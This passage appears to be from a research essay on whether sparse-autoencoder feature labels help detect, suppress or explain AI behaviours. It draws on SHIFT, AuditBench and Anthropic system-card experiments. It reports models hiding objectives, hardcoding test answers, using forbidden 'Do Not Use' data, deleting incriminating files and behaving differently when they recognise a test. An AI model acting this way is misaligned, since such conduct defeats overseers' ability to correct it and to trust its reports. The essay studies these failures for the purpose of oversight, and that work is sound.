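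If the developer has examples of the behaviour, a probe will usually detect it better than SAE features will. Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses only the features has less to work with. Improving the features' labels can't restore that information.

A labelled feature can be turned into an alarm without collecting examples first, which makes it attractive for behaviour that nobody has caught yet. But without examples, nobody can measure how much the alarm misses. It could miss a lot, since the "deception" features mostly stayed inactive while Gemma 2 lied.

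### Suppressing a behaviour

To suppress a behaviour, an overseer has to know each feature's effect and its sign. Suppose ten features are all accurately labelled "concealment". On some scale of how much the model conceals, three of them add 4, 3 and 1, one subtracts 5, and six have no effect. If the effects add up, the ten together contribute 4 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 3.

| Features suppressed | Change in concealment |
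|---|---|
| All ten | −3 |
| The three that promote it | −8 |
| Only the two strongest promoters | −7 |
| Only the one that restrains it | +5 |
| One chosen at random | −0.3 on average |

Suppressing all ten features achieves less than half of the possible reduction in concealment. Because concealment still falls, as the label suggested it would, there is no obvious reason to look for a feature that was restraining it. If the restraining feature subtracted 9 instead of 5, suppressing the whole group would increase concealment by 1.

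Suppressing the six features that have no effect on concealment could still do harm. They may matter for something else, such as keeping a user's medical details private, and the overseer would be damaging that without reducing concealment.

Testing the features one at a time would avoid most of this. Running the model on 100 prompts, once normally and once with each of the ten features ablated, takes 1,100 runs. The overseer should also suppress the chosen features together, because their combined effect often differs from the sum of their individual effects. The label is still useful for narrowing a dictionary of perhaps 100,000 features down to ten.

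### Measuring effects before reading labels

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) put the steps in the opposite order. Their method, SHIFT, starts with the features that affect a classifier's decisions, and a person then removes the ones that shouldn't.

The method was tested on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do perfectly well by learning gender and ignoring profession. The aim was to build a classifier that would still work on male nurses and female professors, without using any labelled examples of them.

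For each feature, they estimated how much setting its activation $a$ to zero would change the classifier's loss:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct profession $y$ for biography $x$. A positive result means the feature was helping. Gradients gave an estimate for every feature without a separate ablation for each.

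This step can't distinguish gender from profession. On the training data, a feature for "she" and a feature for hospital work both help to identify nurses, and measuring their effect on accuracy wouldn't show that only one is a legitimate clue. That judgement has to be based on what the features mean. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 influential features in Pythia 70M irrelevant to profession.

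The table shows the results for Pythia on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
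| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In Gemma 2 2B, worst-group accuracy was 50.0% after ablation alone and rose to 92.9% after retraining. The person had removed 43 of 46 features, so the ablation probably also removed some information the classifier needed. Because the person kept only three features, we also can't infer much from this result about how fine-grained their judgement had to be.

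Critics object, with good reason, that the test was too easy. Gender in these biographies shows up mostly in particular words, such as "she" and "his". Ablating only the ten chosen features that sit right after the embedding, where the model has only looked up each word, gave Pythia 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. A simple classifier trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted did even better without an SAE, reaching 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

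This means the experiment tested SHIFT on features for individual words, whose relevance a person can judge almost at a glance. The critics acknowledge that this doesn't refute SHIFT. A harder test would be to remove the tendency to reward flattery from a model that scores other models' answers, while keeping its preference for correct ones. A feature labelled "agreement" could contribute to either.

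### Finding something to test

Labels need the least reliability when they are used only to suggest what to look at next. Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on this point. They argue that detection and steering start with a concept and need a feature that matches it, while discovery produces the concept as its result.

The main example is a method for finding what makes news headlines popular. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the features that best predict engagement, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". To test it, they have a model mark which headlines are about protests, then compare the clicks on those headlines with the clicks on the rest. This test doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter if the feature missed half of the protest headlines.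 A similar method, applied to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, revealed some unwelcome patterns, including high win rates for toxic answers.

If a "concealment" feature is unusually active, an auditor can question the model and see whether it conceals anything. If the label is wrong, the auditor loses an afternoon. Missing a behaviour because no label ever appears for it is more serious, since the auditor only checks behaviours that a label points to. The lack of an active "deception" feature is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

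*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that objective, then challenged teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, but when a team had several tools, its success doesn't show how much labelled features contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools separately. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the behaviour. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and gave the agent the labels of the most active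 features, after filtering out positions where the labels had no common theme.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The SAE labels made little difference for any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and was black-box, meaning it used only the model's text. A helper model wrote many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text.

The labels had one clear success. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one version, an agent using chat alone discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. SAE labels about AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent a topic to ask about, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the black-box tools still did better, with 15 of 16 each.

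In another case, the agent failed to make use of an accurate label. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The SAE tool surfaced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think such gaps may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

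Misleading evidence can make an investigation less likely to succeed. When the investigating agent could steer the target model towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent went looking for them. The tool used a steering vector built from honest and dishonest answers rather than a labelled feature, but a badly labelled feature could waste an investigator's time in the same way.

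### Explaining a decision

A feature explains why a model made a particular decision only if it affected that decision by the route the explanation describes. This requirement is stricter than those for the other uses, and a feature can be active, or have the right effect on average, without meeting it.

Suppose a model declines to give a user a sales figure while the strongest "concealment" feature from the earlier example is active. The model may be hiding the figure, or the figure may not have been in the documents. Ablating the feature in that conversation would help to settle the question. If the model still declines, the feature probably wasn't the reason, unless a backup mechanism took over. If the model now produces the figure, the feature contributed to the refusal, but the overseer still has to work out how.

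Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one of the most detailed uses of labelled features that any developer has published.

### Labelled features in system cards

In 100 test scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but it mentioned that it was being tested more than 80% of the time. Anthropic wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

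The researchers compared the final model with an earlier version and found features that had become more active on such tests. They selected four of these, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Machine-generated text", and added six features from other searches. They also built four steering vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed the 14 directions one at a time.

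Suppressing any of the chosen features made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing others left the rate at zero. Ten random features, suppressed at the same strength, had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and never led to misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that any sufficiently strong steering would have had the same result. The researchers chose steering strengths by hand to make the effects as visible as possible, so the percentages don't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

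In this case, interventions were run after the features were labelled, and they revealed something the labels hadn't suggested. In another test, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use", which it normally refused to use. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it trained on the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. The feature seems to help restrain misbehaviour, much like the invented feature that subtracts 5. A developer who saw only the name might have suppressed it, hoping to reduce fake content.

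A feature can affect a behaviour and still be a poor way to detect it. Anthropic tried to use the same four features to predict which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

An internal sense of being tested may both make the model mention the test and keep it from misbehaving. Alternatively, mentioning the test may itself prevent the misbehavior. Both explanations fit the data, and Anthropic does not claim to know the mechanism. The difference matters to developers because training a model not to mention tests would be harmless in the first case but might be harmful in the second.

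Results like these may not carry over to the next model, so the effects of similarly named features need testing again in each new model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* compares these results with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, where similar steering again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that a change in training had made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

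Later system cards put more weight on the effects of features from the start. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, describes SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to find which of them had causal effects. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that they checked whether the model's behaviour changed when they suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

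Anthropic has also begun to replace fixed labels with descriptions written for a particular moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model, $V$, to describe an activation vector $h$ in ordinary prose, and another, $R$, to rebuild the vector from the description. The two learn together to minimise

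$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the same kind of objective as an SAE's, with text in place of a list of features. It rewards descriptions for preserving information about the activation, so they may not show which parts of that information the model later uses. The descriptions also contain invented details, though these usually fit the theme. For example, a description of an activation from a passage about one dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

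But because $R$ turns text back into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the result. In the "grab it" couplet, they changed every reference to the rabbit rhyme into one about a mouse, then steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the vectors $R$ rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

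The method was useful for finding leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game. Agents that could read the descriptions found the cause of its misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without access to the data that caused it.

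A more recent system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, has drawn criticism for not including an intervention. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In November 2026, 43% of conversations scored that high, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

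The objection is fair. A score of 6 already implies a causal claim, but a judge assigns that score by interpreting the evidence. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows what a direct test could look like.

### Labels, probes and behavioural tests

Some researchers would rely much less on labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compares AI safety with medicine, where regulators approve a drug because trials have shown what it does to patients, even if nobody fully understands how it works. On this view, developers should focus on predicting and controlling what a model does, and worry less about what its features represent.

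Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after simple methods beat SAEs at detection and steering. The team later proposed judging interpretability tools by their performance on practical tasks that stand in for safety goals. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the proposal but points out that a researcher may not notice when such a task stops reflecting the safety goal.

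Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Sonnet 4.5 would have received a perfect score if judged only by its behaviour in the 100 scenarios. Anthropic concluded that audits of a model's internals should become a standard part of safety testing before release. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing game in which access to models' text alone was not enough to identify those hiding their abilities.

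These cases support looking inside models more strongly than they support relying on labels. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the vectors made from pairs of prompts also reduced mentions of testing, and suppressing one of them made the model delete incriminating files. Researchers could build that vector without an SAE or an automatic label, but they had to know what they were looking for.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which failures people expect. Developers who can name a failure in advance can write tests for it, collect examples and train a probe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems can all be named in advance, in which case labelled features add little. Labels appeal more to people who worry about behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

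*AuditBench* comes close to testing that hope, because its investigator didn't know which behaviour it was looking for. Labels seldom helped. But its designers had trained each behaviour into the model deliberately and narrowly, and many of the behaviours were visible in ordinary conversation, so an agent that asked enough varied questions had a good chance of finding them. Labels would be more useful for finding a behaviour that appears only in situations no tester has imagined, but no benchmark can easily include one.
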